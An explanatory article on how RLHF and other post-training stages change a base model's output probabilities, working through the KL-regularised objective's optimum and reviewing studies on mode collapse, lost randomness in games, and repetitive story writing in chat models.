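# How RLHF can hide or remove abilities of the base model and make chat models sensitive to prompt style

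## Base models, chat models and the claim about RLHF

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the response one token at a time. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT are trained in two stages. During pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. During post-training, they train the base model further until it behaves like an assistant. The result is a tuned model, which research papers also call an aligned, instruct or chat model.

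Critics argue that post-training makes a model useful but also narrows it. They mostly blame reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage in which developers train the model to score highly on a learned estimate of human preferences. In this view, which a 2023 forum comment proposed as a hypothesis, a tuned model loses or hides abilities that its base model still shows, reasons worse on unfamiliar problems and depends heavily on how the user writes the prompt. The claim is hard to assess in that form because it combines several effects and several training stages.

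### Continuing text and answering questions

According to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, pretraining usually uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens of text from web pages, books, code and documents. At each position, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network to make that token more probable. This procedure doesn't distinguish questions from answers. The European Open Source AI Index calls a base model a "text prediction engine", and in documents a question is often followed by something other than its answer. In an example from Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, as a quiz sheet would.

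The book also compares how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, adds who governed Florida that year, and then produces what look like fragments of web pages: dated news items about an executive order and internet gambling, a line that begins with "search", and an encyclopedia-style sentence about the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, responds "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

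Both models give the right name, but they put different text around it. According to a course page from Aalto University, a tuned model still predicts the next token, but the further training changes which continuations are likely. Tülu could in principle still produce the scraps of web text, but they have become very improbable.

### The stages of post-training

The classic recipe comes from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the base model on those pairs, with the same next-token objective as before. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated response $y$, training minimises

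$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the demonstration, after the prompt and the tokens before it. The model thus learns to imitate one particular response, token by token.

SFT also introduces the chat template, the special tokens and role labels that wrap a conversation before a tuned model processes it. In an example from the RLHF Book, a developer instructs the assistant to talk like a pirate, and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The software combines the instruction and the question, in that order, into a single string. Each of the two starts with an opening marker and a role label, "system" for the instruction and "user" for the question, and ends with a closing marker. The string ends with another opening marker and the label "assistant". The model continues from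 there until it produces a closing marker. A base model needs no template, since the user just types the beginning of a text. The later stages of post-training all use the template too, so a tuned model has learned to be an assistant almost entirely within it.

The next step is to train a reward model. Human labellers, or nowadays often AI models, compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second language model, usually starting from the SFT model, to give each response a number $r(x, y)$ that predicts these choices:

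$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that either one is preferred. If one response's reward is 2 higher, the predicted chance that it is preferred is about 88%.

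In the reinforcement learning step, the SFT model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward is only a proxy for what people want, and optimizing it too strongly can produce poor responses with high scores. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model. Unlike SFT, which only trains the model to imitate examples, RLHF scores whole responses and makes low-scoring ones less probable.

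Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. Lambert estimates that DPO reaches 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost, and he describes it as the dominant method for open models in 2024. Findings about open "RLHF models" from that period may therefore come from models trained with DPO.

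Training recipes have since grown longer. According to the RLHF Book, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 demonstrations and then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by about 10,000 prompts of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer, so no reward model is needed. DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, went through SFT on more than 100,000 samples, then large-scale RLVR, then SFT again on about 800,000 samples, and finally reinforcement learning that mixed verifiable rewards with preferences.

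Lambert holds nearly the opposite view of post-training from the critics. He argues that a base model has far more ability than is readily apparent and that post-training draws it out, which he calls the elicitation theory. He points to OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when the Allen Institute updated the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. The critics could still be right, because the same training could bring out the abilities that benchmarks measure and hide others. Lambert also doesn't expect the theory to hold everywhere. He thinks it will fit light post-training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones used for frontier models, where reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computation, though it still took up only about 5% for R1.

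### Two senses of "out of distribution"

Arguments about RLHF often rely on the phrase "out of distribution", which means unlike the data used in some training stage. The phrase covers two separate situations.

One concerns the model's outputs. A tuned model writes text that is unlike pretraining text. For example, few web pages would continue the sentence about 2006 by starting it again, giving the dates of two presidential terms and stopping. Developers intend this shift, and the KL penalty limits its size. The shift could still do harm if the output distribution (the probabilities the model gives to all possible responses) lost useful responses along with the scraps of web text.

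The other concerns the user's prompt, which may be unlike the prompts in post-training, such as half a short story, a page of raw server logs or a transcript without chat markers. Post-training includes little direct training on such inputs, so the model's behaviour on them depends on how its training on other prompts generalises. The KL penalty doesn't directly protect against changes in this behaviour, because training computes it only on the prompts in the RLHF dataset.

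An unfinished news article with no chat template is common in pretraining data but very unusual in post-training data. The reverse is true of a polite request inside a template. Calling either one "out of distribution" is uninformative without also naming the training stage.

### Four testable parts of the claim

The most extreme part of the claim is that post-training *erases* abilities, so that the network's parameters no longer support something the base model could do. Evidence for erasure would be an ability that the base model shows and that no prompt, amount of sampling or brief retraining can restore in the tuned model. One prompt that restores the ability is enough to refute erasure, but failed prompts can't prove it, because an untried prompt might still work. Recovery after long retraining is ambiguous, since the retraining may have taught the ability afresh.

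A milder possibility is that the abilities are still present but *hidden*. The tuned model would then do worse than its base model in ordinary use but catch up under other conditions, for example without the chat template, with worked examples in the prompt, or when researchers sample many responses and count a problem as solved if any of them is correct (pass@k, where k is the number of responses). If the tuned model still did worse under all such conditions, that would suggest the abilities had been erased.

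Testing the part of the claim about reasoning on unfamiliar problems requires problems that differ from the post-training material. The strong version is that the tuned model does worse than its base model on those problems, and the weak version is that its performance drops more than the base model's when the problems become unfamiliar. If the tuned model's performance drops more but it still scores higher than the base model, the result supports the weak version and contradicts the strong one. A tuned model that kept its full lead over the base model on unfamiliar problems would count against both.

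Finally, the critics hold that a tuned model's outputs depend more on the *style of the prompt* than a base model's do. Researchers test this by rewording or reformatting prompts without changing their meaning and measuring how much the results vary. The test supports the claim only if the tuned model's results vary more than the base model's on the same task, because a weakness that both models share cannot come from post-training.

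Discussions of all four parts often mention an "alignment tax", the performance a model loses on other tasks when developers train it to be helpful and safe. Researchers usually measure the tax as a drop in benchmark scores, which gives little information about the cause. If a model's score falls from 60 to 55, the tax is five points whether the network has lost the ability or the tuned model now phrases its answers in a way that the scoring program fails to recognise.

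### Why a fair comparison is hard

It is hard to test a base model and its tuned version fairly because they work best with different prompts. A base model does best with text to continue, often a few worked examples followed by a new problem, while a tuned model is trained to answer a request inside its chat template. According to the documentation for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a pair of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), both models work properly only with the response format used in their training. Identical prompts therefore put either the base model or the tuned one at a disadvantage, while different prompts add a difference besides the tuning.

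Results can depend heavily on whether the prompt includes worked examples. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of open-weight models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, allowing each model 20 responses per problem. With no worked examples in the prompt, the tuned version of Llama 3 70B scored 32.7 percentage points lower than the base version. With eight, the gap was 3.9 points. The base models started each response with a different one of the most probable first tokens, while the tuned models sampled their responses at random, so some of the gap may come from the sampling method rather than the training.

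The choice of scoring program can also affect comparisons between base and chat models. On Math-500, a set of mathematics problems with answers in the typesetting language LaTeX, Munjal and colleagues found the base version of Qwen3-14B ahead by 10.8 points under the standard scoring program but by only 0.8 under another. For Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, switching programs changed which version scored higher, although the gap was less than half a point under both.

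Even a clean gap between a base model and its chat version would not show which stage of training caused it. In most public pairs, the finished product has gone through SFT, preference training and often RLVR, so Munjal and colleagues make no claim about which component produced their results. To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers need the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from immediately before and after that stage.

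The base model may not be a clean starting point either. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, which announces a 400-billion-parameter model, states that most "base" releases already contain some instruction data. The release, which began on January 27, 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*), includes a checkpoint named TrueBase, which Arcee saved after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, before adding any instruction data. TrueBase is a rare and useful baseline, but it is not a matched pair with Arcee's chat model, which comes from the full run of 17 trillion tokens. Arcee's data supplier also generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the full run.

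Some open-weight developers still publish their base models in 2026. DeepSeek, for instance, lists V4-Flash-Base beside the tuned V4-Flash. Others hold some back. According to the model card for Kimi K2 Base, Moonshot AI had to compare it with an older Qwen model because the base version of Qwen3-235B-A22B was not public at the time.

Developers of closed models seldom release the base version, and OpenAI has been withdrawing the access it once gave. In 2023 OpenAI announced that davinci-002 and babbage-002 would replace its original GPT-3 base models from January 4, 2024, and that it had no plans to release more models publicly through the same interface. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page later set a shutdown date of September 28, 2026 for both replacements and recommended chat models instead. A newer version of OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns omits them. OpenAI is also closing its self-serve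 fine-tuning, with no new training jobs from January 6, 2027, which removes one way for outsiders to test whether brief retraining restores an ability. Direct comparisons of base and chat models therefore come almost entirely from open-weight models, and applying their results to the leading closed assistants is extrapolation.

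## How the RLHF objective changes a model's output probabilities

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF maximises an objective that has an exact solution, so anyone can calculate, without access to a model's parameters, what the training would produce if it worked perfectly. This solution is relevant to two of the critics' complaints, that RLHF removes responses the model could once give and that it concentrates probability on a few of the rest.

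### The objective and its solution

Training searches for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is a complete response, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that response, which is the product of its token probabilities. The reward is $r(x,y)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The outer average runs over prompts, and the inner one runs over responses that the model itself writes. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference model on one prompt:

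$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities match for every response and positive otherwise. The positive number $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given increase in the divergence.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best possible model would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several responses if they tied. This would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability on the second-best response would lower the expected reward. Earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation had found that maximising reward made text less fluent and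 less varied.

To solve the version with the penalty, take a single prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. Combining the two terms gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't sum to 1 over all responses, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a proper distribution:

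$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained, and the second is never positive. The objective is therefore highest when the second term is zero, which happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity and notes that maximising reward under a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to matching a fixed target distribution. DPO optimises the same objective, so its target has the same form.

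### A worked example

Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the three products are $0.5 \times e^{1} \approx 1.36$, $0.3 \times e^{0.8} \approx 0.67$ and $0.2 \times e^{0} = 0.2$. Dividing each product by their sum, about 2.23, gives the second row of the table. The other rows come from the same calculation with a weaker penalty.

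| | A (reward 1) | B (reward 0.8) | C (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00002 |
| Optimum, $\beta = 0.01$ | almost 1 | about $10^{-9}$ | about $10^{-44}$ |

Response C becomes less likely in every row, as it should. B is a good response, with 80% of the top reward, but its probability still falls from 30% to 8% when $\beta$ is 0.1. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, a kind of average reward that moves towards the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. Here the threshold is 0.80 at $\beta = 1$, so B stays at 30%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.94, which is above B's reward. With a weak penalty, a response can lose most of its probability merely because a slightly better one exists.

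The normalising constant cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the responses keep their original ratio, whatever the value of $\beta$. For example, if B also had a reward of 1, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C would be about 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08 at $\beta = 1$, and 0.625, 0.375 and 0.00001 at $\beta = 0.1$. C loses probability to A and B, but the ratio of A to B stays at five to three, as in the reference model.

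Such ties are common in RLVR, where the checking program typically gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that in this setting, as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its correct answers unchanged. But if $\beta$ is exactly zero, the objective does not favour a five-to-three split over any other, and a model that only answers A scores as well as one that gives both answers. The paper lists several recent training recipes that set $\beta$ to zero, including one from Mistral AI.

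### Rare responses and unfamiliar prompts

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so a response with non-zero probability under the reference model also has non-zero probability at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this as a corollary and concludes that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, the concentration of probability on a few responses. The proof is correct, but the conclusion is too strong, because a non-zero probability can still be too small to matter in practice. At $\beta = 0.1$, response C appears about once in 60,000 samples. A user would need about 41,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it, compared with three or four from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.01$, a user could not feasibly sample enough responses to find it.

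At the optimum, RLHF cannot remove a response completely, but it can make the response so rare that nobody encounters it. The calculation applies to each prompt separately, so an ability that has become rare in ordinary use may become common again under another prompt, if the same words have a higher reference probability or earn a higher reward there.

Training computes the KL penalty only on the prompts in $D$, so the formula for $\pi^*$ doesn't determine how the model responds to other prompts. Two models that agree on every prompt in $D$ have the same value of $J$ even if they behave completely differently on all others. Training will still change the model's responses to those other prompts, because the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Some developers add pretraining text to the RLHF step to limit such changes.

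Even when a type of prompt occurs in $D$, the KL penalty may do little to preserve the model's behaviour on it if it is rare. Suppose one training prompt in a thousand asks the model to continue a story, and the KL divergence on those prompts grows to 5, a large shift. The average penalty rises by only $0.005\beta$. This matters because the network can't optimise its behaviour on each prompt separately. If a change to the parameters improves the reward on common prompts but distorts behaviour on rare ones, the common prompts have more influence on the average.

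### RLHF as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as an instance of Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, which gives the probability of each text before any feedback. The factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the updated distribution. Training a network to approximate the posterior is then a case of variational inference, which picks the closest available distribution to a target that is hard to compute directly.

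The analogy is exact in one of their examples, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta = 1$. Then $e^{r(y)}$ is that probability, and multiplying it by the prior and normalising gives the distribution of the reference model's texts *given that* they are inoffensive. A user could draw from the same distribution without training by sampling from the reference model and discarding each text with probability equal to its chance of being offensive. On this reading, ideal RLHF selects among texts that the reference model could already write, which fits Lambert's elicitation theory.

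In the Bayesian reading, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 has the same effect as counting each piece of evidence ten times, since $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $(e^{r})^{1/\beta}$. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, and the reward model predicts that labellers would prefer the first 70% of the time. When rewards are fitted to comparisons in the usual way, $e^{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}$ equals the odds of 70 to 30. The optimal model therefore writes the two responses in that proportion at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it writes the first about 4,800 times as often as the second.

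Such confidence is hard to justify given how much labellers disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between labellers of 68% in an early summarisation project and 72% for InstructGPT. Even when labellers are divided, the model can learn to favour one answer almost every time. A slight preference among labellers for familiar wording, known as typicality bias in one explanation of why models lose variety, would be amplified in the same way.

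Korbak and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that RLHF succeeds because of the KL penalty rather than the pursuit of reward. They argue that maximising reward alone makes a model degenerate, while a related method that matches a target distribution without reinforcement learning works about as well as RLHF. They credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. They concede that their account is preliminary. It doesn't explain why average reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in one set of RLHF experiments, and it offers little guidance on how to choose $\beta$.

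The account helps distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The target distribution may be bad, or training may fail to reach a good one. Much of the disagreement about mode collapse is over which of these causes it.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same solution but are much more pessimistic. They argue that under common settings the target distribution itself has a single peak, so a model that loses variety has solved its training problem correctly. More computation, better data or a better algorithm would only bring the model closer to that target. They informally count a target as having several peaks if it gives all high-reward responses high probability.

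Their argument has two parts, the first of which concerns unequal rewards. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a commonly used value, the higher-reward response becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Kruszewski and colleagues use as an example of a strong penalty, it becomes only 2.7 times as likely. The severity of the collapse therefore depends on how large the reward gaps are relative to $\beta$.

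GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a small artificial problem with two high-reward regions. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicts that the optimum switches from the first region to the second when $\beta$ falls below about 0.132. In their simulation, the switch happened between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

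This part of the argument applies well to RLHF because a learned reward model outputs a continuous score. Two equally good answers rarely receive exactly the same score, and a weak penalty magnifies any difference.

The second part concerns equal rewards, where "collapse" is a misleading word. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if two correct answers have the same reward, no value of $\beta$ will raise the probability of the rarer one relative to the more common one. If the reference model splits 99 to 1 between them, so does the optimum. They count that as a target with a single peak, which is fair under their definition, but the reference model had the same peak. In this case the objective preserves existing narrowness, whereas the critics claim that training adds narrowness. The revised conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes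 mass concentrating on "a single high-reward region", and that description has the same limitation.

Their own experiment with equal rewards suggests that something besides the target affects the trained model's output probabilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to output either 1 or 2 in a required format, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured.

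According to the formula, the two numbers should have kept their original ratio. A run that stops producing 2s has overshot the optimum, unless the base model almost never wrote a 2. If most of the runs settled on 1, some presumably settled on 2, which reverses the base model's preference. The equal-reward optimum doesn't allow that reversal at any positive $\beta$, so it can't explain those runs.

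When GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the rewards so that the optimum gave 1 and 2 the same probability, many runs learned to produce them in nearly equal shares. A better target can evidently counteract the collapse, even if the original target didn't fully cause it.

One might hope to avoid the problem by swapping the two models in the penalty, using $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, known as forward KL, in place of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, known as reverse KL. Many researchers expect forward KL to keep more variety, since it charges the model heavily for abandoning anything that the reference model does. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then has a different form,

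$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This target can collapse too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a large enough reward gap relative to $\beta$ will push any desired share of the probability onto the best strategy.

Switching to forward KL still makes rare responses much more likely. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, the forward-KL optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of about 86%, 12% and 2%, while the usual penalty leaves C with 0.002%. At $\beta = 0.001$, the forward-KL optimum gives A more than 99.8%, so GX-Chen and colleagues would rightly call it collapsed, but C would still appear about once in 5,000 samples. The form of the penalty therefore matters more to whether sampling can still find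 an ability than their emphasis on $\beta$ and reward gaps suggests.

### Where training departs from the optimum

Real training takes a limited number of steps, each based on a limited number of sampled responses, and it can narrow the range of a model's outputs even when fully optimizing the objective would not. In a simplified example, each response has its own adjustable score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. A training step that follows the gradient of the average reward, with no penalty, changes each score in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the model's current average reward.

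In the earlier case where A and B both have a reward of 1 and C has 0, the average reward is 0.8, so the update is proportional to 0.10 for A, 0.06 for B and −0.16 for C. A's lead over B grows even though the two are equally good, because the model writes A more often and so reinforces it more often. The KL penalty pushes the ratio of A to B back towards five to three with a strength proportional to $\beta$, so with a small $\beta$ and a short run, training can end long before the ratio recovers. B can also take the lead by chance if it is sampled unusually often early in training. Once either answer stops appearing among the samples, the training program has no examples of it to reward. The same process could explain the Qwen runs that settled on 2.

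*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximizing average reward, and describes the KL term as an opposing force that developers must tune carefully. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the combined objective instead. The two accounts predict much the same thing for unequal rewards and a small $\beta$. Their predictions differ when rewards are equal, and in that case the experiment with 1s and 2s fits the first account better.

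Another departure arises if the network cannot represent the target exactly. By the identity derived earlier, training then favors approximations with a low $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. This measure weights each mismatch by how often the trained model writes the response, so it penalizes writing something the target makes improbable much more than omitting something the target makes likely. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the lost diversity of models trained with RLVR to this asymmetry. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a small $\beta$ makes the problem worse. If the network cannot represent the filtered target, the models closest to perfect correctness may be those that repeat a handful of safe answers. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

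GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that the asymmetry matters much for language models. They regard such models as flexible enough to fit almost any target, and a model that fits its target perfectly has zero mismatch by every measure. An experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues suggests that the fit is imperfect in practice. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs automatically, using about 10,000 problems for training and 200 others for testing. Every version of their own method had the same target, the original model's correct proofs in their original proportions, and only the measure of mismatch varied. Versions that penalized omissions heavily solved more of the test problems within 256 attempts than any other method they compared. Versions close to the usual measure were the most accurate on a single attempt. These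 differences suggest that the measure, as well as the target, affects how much variety survives.

Developers also rarely train until the objective stops improving. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), drawing on experiments by Gao and colleagues, notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. In those experiments, the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance but not the true reward. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, also limits how far the model can move in each step. Neither early stopping nor the step limit leads to $\pi^*$ in general, so a finished model may not match the formula for the $\beta$ that its developers report.

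The KL penalty normally keeps the model close to its SFT version rather than to the base model. If SFT has already cut a response's probability from 20% to 0.2%, the penalty pulls its probability toward 0.2%. A low KL divergence in a training report therefore shows that RLHF moved the model only a little from its SFT version, but it doesn't measure how far SFT had already moved the model from the base model.

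## Variety, calibration and the prediction of human choices

Most benchmark questions have one correct answer, so a model can concentrate its probability on a single response without doing worse. Other tasks need a spread of probabilities. A model that simulates a die should give each face the same chance, one that plays rock-paper-scissors should choose its moves unpredictably, and one that answers an uncertain question should leave some probability for the alternatives. RLHF's objective gives reason to expect that it concentrates probability, which would make tuned models worse than base models at these tasks. They usually are, and these tasks provide the strongest evidence for a real loss of ability.

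### Random numbers and unpredictable moves

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One of the four is Meta's own Llama Instruct. The other three come from the Tülu 3 project. One had only SFT, one had SFT and DPO, and one went through the full recipe, which ends with reinforcement learning. All four start from the same base model, so the comparison is cleaner than most.

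In the simplest test, West and Potts asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid responses. The base models produced 7 most often, a number people also favour when they try to be random. The tuned models produced 7 much more often still, and their chi-squared distance from a uniform distribution was at least roughly ten times that of the base models. Llama Instruct produced 7 most of the time, while the version with only SFT was the closest to uniform of the tuned models. The 70B models were less uniform than the 8B ones, whether base or tuned.

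West and Potts report that the bias persists after they allow for the possibility that post-training simply sharpens all of a model's probabilities. A user could undo such sharpening by raising the temperature setting, which flattens the probabilities before sampling.

The models gave more mixed results when asked for ten random numbers in one response. At 8B the base model was again the most uniform, with a chi-squared value of 13.9 against 52 to 129 for the tuned versions. At 70B all three Tülu versions, at 18 to 23, were closer to uniform than the base model, at 29. The Tülu versions achieved this by avoiding repeats. Ten independent draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one such sequence in 650 has none. Yet the most common number of repeats was zero for every tuned model and three for the base models. The larger Tülu models could therefore cover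 the whole range when their earlier choices were visible in the text, but their sequences did not resemble random ones.

West and Potts then tested the models in games where a predictable player loses. The opponent was a program that computed the model's probability for each move and played the best counter to the most likely move. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds. In hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place each round and the program searched one place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

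| | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

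The base models scored highest in every column, although they lost more rounds of rock-paper-scissors than they won. SFT alone lowered scores by only a few points in rock-paper-scissors but by about 45 to 50 in hide and seek. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, which was not consistently true of the base models.

The scores measure predictability and are weak evidence of results against people, because no ordinary opponent can look up a player's move probabilities. Software can also supply random numbers far more reliably than any language model, as West and Potts acknowledge. The tests are mainly useful for diagnosis, because they show a loss on tasks where the right distribution is known exactly and there is no dispute about which model is closer to it.

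### Poems and stories

Creative writing has no correct distribution, which makes a loss of variety harder to measure. West and Potts compared poems by the 70B base model, Llama Instruct and the full Tülu version. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four everyday topics, such as coffee and sleep. Annotators compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness and overall preference, making 720 comparisons in all. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but it never wrote the most pleasant one, and its poems had the lowest median rank for preference.

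Preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and almost not at all with originality (−0.08). A reward model fitted to such preferences would push a model towards pleasant poems without rewarding originality. However, the sample is tiny, and choosing a single winner per topic favours a model whose poems vary widely in quality.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024), an earlier study, examined whether tuned models can write as different kinds of author. It collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The prompts described an author by education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, and also varied the audience, the type of story and the opening phrase of the instruction. Each model wrote one story for every combination of these options, for a total of 1,458 stories per model. The oldest model, davinci-instruct-beta, had only instruction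 tuning. The second, text-davinci-003, also had RLHF, and the third, gpt-3.5-turbo, had further tuning for conversation.

Hamilton used software to group the stories by shared vocabulary. Most stories from the two older models fitted no coherent group, but those from gpt-3.5-turbo fell into specific groups, including one marked by the words "kofi", "tree", "village" and "man". Names such as Amara also recurred in its stories whichever author the prompt described. Hamilton concluded that the newest model was close to losing the ability to vary the implied author, and attributed this to excessive alignment.

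All three models were already tuned, so the experiment can't show what a base model would have done with the same prompts. It is also only weak evidence that RLHF caused the repetition, because the second model had been through RLHF and still wrote stories with little in common. The later conversational tuning or other differences between the models may have contributed more.

Current models are repetitive. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models five versions of the request "write a story", running each version 1,000 times per model. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%.

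Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of these words in the training data of OLMo 3, which is public. They counted how often "Elias" occurs per million words:

| Text | "Elias" per million words |
|---|---|
| Contemporary English novels | 2.7 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.0 |
| Fiction in the post-training data | 52.7 |
| Stories written by the four models | 2,428 |

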